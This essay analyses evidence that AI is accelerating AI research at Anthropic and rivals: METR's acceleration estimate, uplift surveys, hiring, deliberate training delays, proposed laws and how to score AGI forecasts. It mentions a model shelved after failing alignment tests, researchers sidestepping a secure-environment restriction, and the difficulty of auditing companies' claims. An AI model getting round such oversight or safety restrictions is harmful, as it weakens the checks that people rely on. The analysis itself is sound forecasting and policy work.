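METR's estimate of 1.9 depends on models that the public can't use. It is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 in Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace, but that the unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

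The measured acceleration also depends on the date chosen for the bend, where the line fitted to older models gives way to a steeper one fitted to newer models. In the spring, when Mythos was the newest model, Anthropic's data gave an acceleration of 1.86 or 4.28 depending on that date, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. METR had more models after the bend, which should make its result more stable. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR also tried different statistical methods, changed the benchmarks and left out certain models, and that almost every version still gave an acceleration of around two.

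Those checks don't remove the doubt about the baseline. METR compares the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and concedes that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also arrived during that period. Epoch AI found that, on three of four measures, progress with reasoning models best fit a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

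Suppose Anthropic's pace had already doubled eight months before October 2025. The average pace over the 19-month baseline would then be 1.4 times its starting pace, and a pace 1.9 times that average would be only about 1.35 times the pace of the baseline's last eight months. The switch to reasoning models would explain part of the headline increase, so AI would have added much less in the past year than that figure suggests. Nobody has published a breakdown of Anthropic's baseline that would show whether this happened.

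Rodriguez recounts a different objection from Ord, that part of the rise may be a one-off jump from the unusual size of Mythos's training run. After allowing for that jump, Ord estimates from the scores that progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before. For example, suppose the index used to rise ten points a year and rose 19 in the past year. If five of those points came from the size of Mythos, the other 14 would be 1.4 times the earlier yearly rise.

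METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That counts against Ord's reading but does not rule it out, because a company can increase its computing power steadily and still use it unevenly, training modest models for a year and then one very large one. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, makes the more important reply that METR relied mainly on other evidence and the scores are only the part it could publish. This is a fair defence of METR's judgement, but outsiders still have only a chart that fits 1.4 about as well as 1.9.

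Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals had. If it was catching up, its progress should slow now that it is at the front, because it can no longer copy methods that others have shown to work.

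The index could overstate or understate how much progress has sped up. It consists of tasks that a program or another model can grade, and METR does not know whether messier work has sped up as much. Naam notes that Anthropic has not published data on real work as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't check this. The index could also understate progress because a score close to 100% has little room to rise, however much the model improves. METR found that the rise in mathematics scores had not sped up much even while AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

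### How much of the increase comes from AI

The published case for AI as the main cause rests partly on timing. The acceleration began around October 2025, by which time Claude could write code for hours without help. Anthropic's researchers also told METR that AI had greatly sped up work in their own areas. One described finding promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. Rodriguez reports that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

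The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR itself thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when progress sped up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* recounts that Anthropic credited human research when it first reported the jump at Mythos. The stronger argument is that progress stayed fast after those early causes should have faded, but METR's reasons for believing that AI sustained it are redacted.

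Tadepalli set out to cast doubt on METR's result using public data but largely confirmed it. On reflection, Tadepalli became less comfortable attributing the result to AI. The strongest objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not for experiments.

Greenblatt's formula for converting uplift into pace shows how much this could matter. The table gives the uplift to Anthropic's researchers that would explain a given overall pace, depending on how far computing power for experiments had risen above its usual trend.

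| Pace, as a multiple of the old rate | Experiments on trend | Twice the trend | Four times the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (Ord's reading) | 2.4 | 1.3 | None |
| 2 (METR's judgement) | 5.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 3 (near the top of METR's range) | 12 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

If Anthropic had doubled its experiments relative to trend, AI would need to make researchers about three times as productive, rather than five. That is close to the 2.5-fold uplift Kwa inferred from how much code Anthropic's staff write. METR's twofold pace could therefore be right even if the staff's reports of a twelvefold uplift are far too high. Cotra would put all the figures in the table higher, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which the formula doesn't account for.

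Tadepalli expects that Anthropic expanded its experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive. If so, AI is still an indirect cause of the extra progress. But the share of the speed-up that came from chips matters for a forecast, because AI's contribution can grow as the models improve, whereas a company can run out of chips to move from other uses to experiments.

If each unit of AI progress costs more than the last, as Garicano and Imas found, a company could also speed up by raising its spending faster. Suppose each threefold increase in all research resources produces the same gain in capability. A company that switched from tripling those resources each year to multiplying them by nine would double its pace without any help from AI. Few companies could do that for long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, which suggests how hard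 ninefold growth would be.

Cunningham and colleagues list growth in data and growth in training compute as separate inputs that analysts would need to measure. A single purchase of data would help only temporarily, but a company that bought more and better practice environments every year could sustain a faster pace. METR saw figures on data efficiency and presumably considered this, but outsiders can't tell how much data growth explained.

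The evidence suggests that AI made a real contribution, but it doesn't support a share as precise as 80%. A share of half would easily fit everything Anthropic has allowed METR to publish. If AI caused half of a rise from 1 to 1.4, it would have produced a speed-up of 1.2, which would add little to the case for AGI in 2027–2028. If it caused half of a rise from 1 to 2, the speed-up would be 1.5, an important change in a single year.

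### Why researchers' own estimates mislead

Programmers' impressions of how much AI helps them have been badly wrong before. In METR's early-2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

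That result is weak evidence about today's models, which are far better. But it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps or hinders them. Waiting for an AI to finish can feel easier than working, and people may not count the time they spend reviewing and fixing its output.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and described the new data in a February progress report (METR, 2026). Developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though neither result ruled out no effect. The design had also become harder to use because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true gain was probably larger. Every future trial of this kind will face this problem, because fewer people will agree to work without AI as it becomes more useful.

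Anthropic gathered its figures less carefully than either trial did. Its staff answered informal Slack polls by choosing an emoji to show how much the latest model had sped up their work. By October, users of the best internal model reported an average of about 12. According to The Indian Express, that was double the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company.

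In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier survey, saying that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and their framing could affect the answers. Tadepalli suspects that asking for a multiple encourages people to give large numbers. Someone willing to report being 12 times as productive might hesitate to report being 1,100% more productive.

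People may also overestimate how much AI speeds up their work because they remember their best days. Tadepalli wrote a review of METR's report in eight hours with AI and thinks it would otherwise have taken a full working week. That is a fivefold speed-up on one piece of writing, and Tadepalli does not claim to be five times as productive in general. A researcher who saves four days on one task and nothing on the rest of a month's work saves about a fifth of their time overall.

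The reported doubling of uplift can be tested even if its level can't. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling uplift from 6 to 12 should raise the pace of progress from about 2.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, if experiments stay on trend. If the index keeps rising at about twice the old rate through 2027, the polls are measuring enthusiasm or greater use of AI, not research progress. That would be strong evidence against a 2027–2028 forecast that extrapolates the polls, but almost no evidence against a ten-year forecast, which doesn't need them.

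### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

If AI agents were the main reason for Anthropic's acceleration, other companies with good agents should be speeding up too. OpenAI's November report gives the most detailed figures on how much its researchers use agents. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, about double the September figure. In September, OpenAI said its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

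Spending on this scale shows that OpenAI believes agents are useful, but not that research has sped up as much as spending has grown. Researchers don't pay for the agents, so they have little reason to stop using them when an extra dollar of spending produces less than a dollar of value. Agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers give them, so some of the work is wasted.

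OpenAI's survey is more informative because it asked researchers what they would give up to keep the latest coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff, which imply Tadepalli's uplift of about 1.3. By Greenblatt's formula, losing 30% of the computing power for experiments would cut algorithmic progress by about 15%, and an uplift of 1.34 would make up for that.

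The survey's respondents never had to make the trade, and few people can judge how their team would manage with 40% fewer staff. The survey also leaves out whatever GPT-5.2, the alternative on offer, already contributed. But METR's comparison covers roughly the past year too, so gains since GPT-5.2 should be a large part of what it measured. If Anthropic's researchers had gained as little as the respondents reported and doubled their experiments, the pace would have risen to about 1.4 times the old rate, the same as in Ord's sceptical reading of the index.

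The final piece of OpenAI's evidence is the rate at which its models improve. As Mother Jones noted, OpenAI found only a small increase on a measure similar to Anthropic's index. This is the best available reason to doubt that AI has doubled the pace of research generally. Suppose someone thought there was a 75% chance that AI was the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, and that OpenAI's small increase had a 30% chance of occurring if so and a 60% chance if not. Seeing that increase should lower their confidence from 75% to 60%.

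The drop is modest because there are other explanations. Anthropic may have better internal models or may use them better. OpenAI also released its first reasoning model months before Anthropic did, so its earlier rate of progress already includes more of the gains from reasoning models. The same recent pace would therefore look like a smaller acceleration at OpenAI. The indices may also contain different tasks. Todd argues that agentic coding matters most for a feedback loop in research and would therefore watch Anthropic's index most closely, but that is no reason to expect other companies' progress to match it.

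Google DeepMind poses a different problem. Earlier in 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis argued that the company had fallen behind the frontier because it had lost reinforcement-learning researchers and allocated its computing power badly. Tadepalli had also dismissed it as a competitor, assuming that better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. In the autumn its Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon models did very well on benchmarks. Google DeepMind's published figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If a company's progress now depended largely on how well its models do AI research, a company with weaker models for that work should not have caught up.

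DeepMind's return is only moderate evidence against that claim. The public can compare only released models, and Anthropic may have extended its lead in private. A follower can also progress quickly by copying methods that others have shown to work, and Google has more chips than most of its rivals. The return is stronger evidence against the idea that the first company to automate its research will quickly become impossible to catch. That idea matters to some superintelligence scenarios, but a forecast of AGI by 2028 doesn't depend on it.

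### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic has become less cautious about its acceleration over the year. In August, it said in its public risk report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR got a factor of 1.97 when it applied the same kind of analysis to the company's private data from that time, so the public statement was narrowly true. According to KSL, METR still concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

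The exact figure matters because of a commitment in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models improve. According to Cotra's summary of the July version, Anthropic crosses the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when overall progress reaches, or the company expects it to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause. Comparing with the fastest earlier rate is a better test than METR's comparison with an average, because a slow period in the baseline can't inflate the result.

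In early November Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Rodriguez reports that in a later version the company said it had crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and on what it expected from its next models. A company can be sued for misleading investors, so the statement deserves some weight. But it doesn't independently confirm METR's figure, because the threshold can be met partly through expectations and both judgements draw on much of the same data.

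McCandlish was more guarded on the day METR published, saying that AI was speeding up research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks. The most useful addition would be the growth in computing power for experiments, as a multiple of its earlier trend. That number would reveal little about Anthropic's methods and would answer much of Tadepalli's main objection.

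Anthropic has also begun to publish an index of how much of its research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. More than 90% of the work was at that level or the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude did none of the work without human involvement.

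The increase in the index supports METR's view that AI's contribution has grown. But the acceleration began in October 2025, and four months later Claude was still leading less than 1% of the work. Either AI can speed up research substantially while people direct it closely, as Anthropic's staff told METR, or something else caused the early acceleration. Anthropic derives the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, which may be a better record of who did a task than of whether the task was worth doing.

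### Results that would overturn the finding

The next few models will show whether the faster pace lasts. If progress continues at the rate METR measured, Anthropic's index should rise about as much in the year to October 2027 as it used to rise in two years. Ord's reading implies about 1.4 times the old rate, unless Anthropic makes another unusually large increase in model size. If the index returned to its old rate for the whole year, the average since October 2025 would fall to 1.45 times that rate, and the past year would look like a jump rather than the start of a new trend. The comparison would have to exclude any months in which Anthropic deliberately held back training.

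A forecaster might give such a return to the old rate a 15% chance if AGI arrives by the end of 2028 and 50% if it doesn't. Seeing it would then lower a 50% forecast to 23%. For a ten-year forecast, the chances might be 30% and 45%, since progress at the old rate could still be enough to reach AGI in that time, and a 50% forecast would fall only to 40%.

Progress could stay fast without AI being the cause. By Greenblatt's formula, computing power for experiments would have to be nearly eight times its usual trend to double the pace of progress with no help from AI, and nearly three times the trend to raise the pace to 1.4 times the old rate. If an auditor confirmed growth on that scale, or an equally large increase in spending on data, the acceleration would have come from buying more inputs. Anthropic could not keep increasing them so fast, so this would be strong evidence against a 2027–2028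 forecast that expects the acceleration to compound. It would be weak evidence against a ten-year forecast, though that forecast would then depend more on the supply of chips.

The last possibility is that no other company speeds up. By the end of 2027, agents at OpenAI and Google DeepMind will probably be at least as good as those Anthropic used in 2026. If both companies were improving their models less than 1.2 times as fast as before, as measured by indices that include unreleased models, Anthropic's acceleration would look like catching up or a quirk of its index. That would count strongly against AGI in 2027–2028 but only slightly against AGI within ten years. If all three companies had doubled their pace of improvement, METR's finding would be much better supported, because they can't all have been catching up with one another.

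## What companies and governments do: targets, hiring and deliberate delay

AI companies see their unreleased models months before anyone else, and their goals, hiring and postponed work reveal some of what they expect from those models. This evidence is weaker than a measurement, because a company may announce a goal to please investors or cut hiring for reasons unrelated to AI. But outsiders can observe much of it, and hiring thousands of people just to mislead them would be expensive.

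### OpenAI's goals for 2026 and 2028

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had its "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

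Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and published the result. The definition also sets no minimum success rate. In October OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, so their success rate on tasks of several days was presumably lower. The announcement could still be true, because an intern works under direction and may fail often. But OpenAI could probably have announced success under this definition even if progress had been much slower, so the announcement adds little support to any forecast.

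OpenAI's goal for 2028 is even less precise, because OpenAI doesn't specify a success rate or an outside judge. It describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI behave as people intend). A system that needs supervision could also fall well short of the superhuman AI researcher in the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

Outsiders would therefore learn more from a missed deadline than from a met one. Suppose OpenAI has a 90% chance of announcing its AI researcher by March 2028 if AGI arrives that year, and a 60% chance if it doesn't. An announcement would raise a 50% forecast to 60%, while silence would lower it to 20%. For a ten-year forecast, the chances might be 70% and 60%, and silence would lower a 50% forecast only to 43%.

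OpenAI has also asked its researchers whose ideas went into recent models, a test that is harder to pass by defining terms generously. Infobae reports that they credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some pretraining researchers developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later-stage training and safety monitoring still credited people with everything. If people were still supplying nearly all the core ideas at the end of 2027, that would be strong evidence against a superhuman AI researcher by then, moderate evidence against AGI in 2028 and weak evidence against a ten-year forecast.

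### Engineering jobs when the automated coder is near

A fast-growing company that is about to automate coding may still want more engineers, because AI makes each engineer more productive as long as it needs people for part of the job. Demand for engineers might not collapse until AI can do the whole job. Before then, companies would probably hire fewer beginners, and engineers would probably spend less time writing code and more time directing and checking agents.

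*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that their share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in an interview that experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments and that Claude now does this work, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*.

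A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. If technical hiring tripled over that time, the junior share could have fallen from 27% to 9% with no fall in the number of juniors hired. A company that has become famous can also attract experienced people it could not have hired before. The managers' answers are better evidence that AI played a part. About a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they were hiring less because of it. But Anthropic sells the product it credits, and it published the study shortly before its stock-market listing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026)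 recounts that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned Anthropic's motives and framing.

The figures on working time are more informative. By August, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour of human work, and 19 in research. But about 80% of the time in these sessions was spent waiting for a person to respond. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that an engineer or researcher would need 424 hours a week to read everything the agents produce, so staff can read less than a tenth of it in a normal working week. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. All this would happen on the way to an automated coder, but also if agents still needed direction for another decade. A steep fall in waiting time, without a rise in mistakes, would be a better sign that the automated coder was close.

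Output per engineer is a poor measure of how fast AI is improving. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that in the third quarter the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If the number of engineers has grown as fast as the whole staff, the company now produces about 250 times as much code as it did then, but METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving only about twice as fast.

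Pay is also hard to interpret. In June, Anthropic had $23.7 billion of restricted stock still to record as an expense, over about two years on average. That is roughly $4.5 million per current employee. A company might pay this much because it expects to need its people for years, or because the few decisions that AI can't yet make have become extremely valuable.

OpenAI is still recruiting too. It had more than 800 vacancies in late November, according to Business Today's *OpenAI has over 800 job openings*, and its managers want engineers who can solve problems without depending entirely on AI. But 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers in an internal poll preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. The poll result is closer to the definition of an automated coder than any hiring figure, though it compares AI with one engineer instead of all of them.

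In OpenAI's survey, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team to keep the latest agents rather than use an older model. The survey could become a direct test if it asked only about software engineers and made the alternative no AI at all. An answer of 100% would then nearly meet the definition of an automated coder. A median still below 60% at the end of 2027 would be strong evidence against a 2027–2028 forecast and weak evidence against a ten-year one.

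The wider job market is less informative. UA.News' *US developer job openings rise nearly 15% despite AI* reports that vacancies for US software developers have risen almost 15% since February 2025, mostly in senior posts, but remain about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Employment among early-career developers fell by 20% after generative AI spread. AI may explain part of that fall, but companies had also hired far too many people in the boom that peaked in 2022.

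Employers' explanations don't settle whether AI is causing layoffs. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a survey of over 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had done so because of AI they were already using. New York asks companies to tick a box on their layoff notices if AI was a cause. By late May only one had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies have reasons to leave the box unticked, but also to blame AI in public. 59% of US hiring managers admitted that they emphasize AI because it sounds better than a shortage of money.

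### Delays that companies have chosen

The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Since the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic have deliberately slowed some of their work, though so far by very little.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explains the September call for slower progress as a way to let safety work keep up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just asked for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). On 30 November, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then.

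Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks the model behind the estimate gives a slightly low figure. The delay is so short because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company has also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security. They are about 2% of its staff, but their absence could matter disproportionately because they include some of its senior technical leaders.

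OpenAI's experience in August shows how easily researchers can get around a restriction. The company required its Astra model to run in more secure environments, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers offset about 85% of the drop by moving work to other models. OpenAI's percentages imply that total computing power for reinforcement learning fell by only about 2%.

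Restricting which models may help with research could cause a longer delay. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice as AI takes over research would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and top-expert-dominating AI by about four weeks. The second delay is longer because the waiting period applies to more generations of models.

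Critics doubt that anyone can check such promises. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Anthropic probably did postpone something, because it had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing, where a false statement would have carried legal risk. But outsiders have only the company's word for the exact length of the delay.

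OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Cancelling a release prevents outsiders from testing the model but may not slow research at all, because the company still has the model and what it learned from building it.

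### Proposed limits and existing law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He instead proposes laws that would slow development. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors. Regulators could also block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, though Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposes no specific thresholds.

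On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Pachocki suggested using perplexity to measure ability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could hold perplexity steady and still improve its model by spending computing power on reinforcement learning. A limit of this kind might therefore barely slow AGI, so it wouldn't necessarily excuse a forecast that missed its date.

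No US law yet caps how capable a model may be. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not passed. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. Casar now prioritizes a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but doesn't limit what they build.

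International limits look no closer. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's call in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold China back. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in November, and Trump said they agreed that "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. If only one country imposed a ban, AGI could still arrive in the other, so a forecast has to specify whether its condition covers one country or both.

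### Scoring a forecast when its condition fails

Forecasters could define a substantial slowdown in advance, for example as one of the two leading companies stopping using its best models for research for three months, or a law cutting the computing power available for AI research by a third. Anthropic's actions so far would meet neither test. Setting such a rule is especially important for the AI Futures Project, which wants governments and companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. The group can honestly forecast a danger while trying to prevent it, but if a pause comes, it will need a record of what it expected to happen without one.

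If a slowdown is small, scorers can move the deadline. This table applies Lifland's median estimates to two forecasts. The 60–90-day wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every improved model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption.

| Slowdown | Superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 | Top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of pretraining | First days of January 2028 | First days of January 2029 |
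| 14-day wait | Mid-January 2028 | Late January 2029 |
| 60–90-day wait | End of February 2028 | Mid-April to end of May 2029 |

These estimates are very uncertain, and the group that made them also made one of the forecasts they could be used to defend. But a six-week delay to one training run, while other research continues, can hardly set progress back by much more than six weeks. If there is no superhuman AI researcher in the summer of 2028, Anthropic's delay can't be the explanation unless it grows much longer. Even the largest delay in the table would make almost no difference to a ten-year forecast.

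If governments halted all frontier research for two years from January 2028, a forecast of AGI by the end of 2028 would fail whether or not it had been right about the technology. Scorers should therefore move its deadline to the end of 2030, and the deadline of a ten-year forecast from 2036 to 2038. In the meantime, they can use any prediction that came due before the halt. For example, if OpenAI's agents still failed at most four-to-eight-hour tasks at the end of 2027, that would lower a 50% forecast for 2028 to about 22% on the odds suggested earlier, and the halt would not change this. Scorers can also check predictions about existing models, such as how well they do office work, or about companies that never stopped.

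Companies and governments are more likely to slow down if AGI looks close. Discarding every forecast that assumed no slowdown whenever one occurs would therefore wrongly remove many of the cases in which the forecaster was right. If a substantial slowdown has a 30% chance when AGI is two years away and a 10% chance when it isn't, seeing one should raise a 50% forecast that AGI is two years away to 75%. However, a company whose new model disappoints could claim that it was holding the model back for safety. A return to the old rate of progress after the delay would be evidence for that claim, but an auditor who had tested the model before the announcement could tell sooner.

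### Unreleased models and what companies could disclose

Outsiders mostly test released models, so their results lag behind the best models. Anthropic, for example, held Mythos back from February to June. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best internal model's horizon could more than double during a delay that long. The lag may grow, since Anthropic has postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

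A four-month delay in release matters little to a ten-year forecast, but it could make a correct forecast of AGI by the end of 2028 look wrong. A company might finish an AGI in November 2028 and not release it until the following spring. Scorers should therefore wait at least six months after the deadline before declaring that such a forecast has failed.

Inspection from inside the companies would help more. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work in their offices with access much like an employee's. Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the access so far falls short, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property. METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic shows the same conflict. Mowshowitz also worries that a company could satisfy a legal duty to report risks without revealing much.

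Specific numbers are harder to fudge than general statements about risk. OpenAI wants a law that would require companies to publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. For testing forecasts, the most useful would be:

- the date each frontier model finished training and the date staff began using it for research
- its results on a fixed set of tasks that the company had kept out of training
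- the computing power spent on experiments, on final training and on AI researchers
- the planned date of each large training run, lodged with an auditor beforehand

The last item would answer Tech Trenches' objection, because an auditor could confirm a delay and its length. Companies could publish the rest six months late, when it would be less useful to rivals. The public would then know by mid-2029 whether any company covered by the law had AGI at the end of 2028, even if the company never released it.
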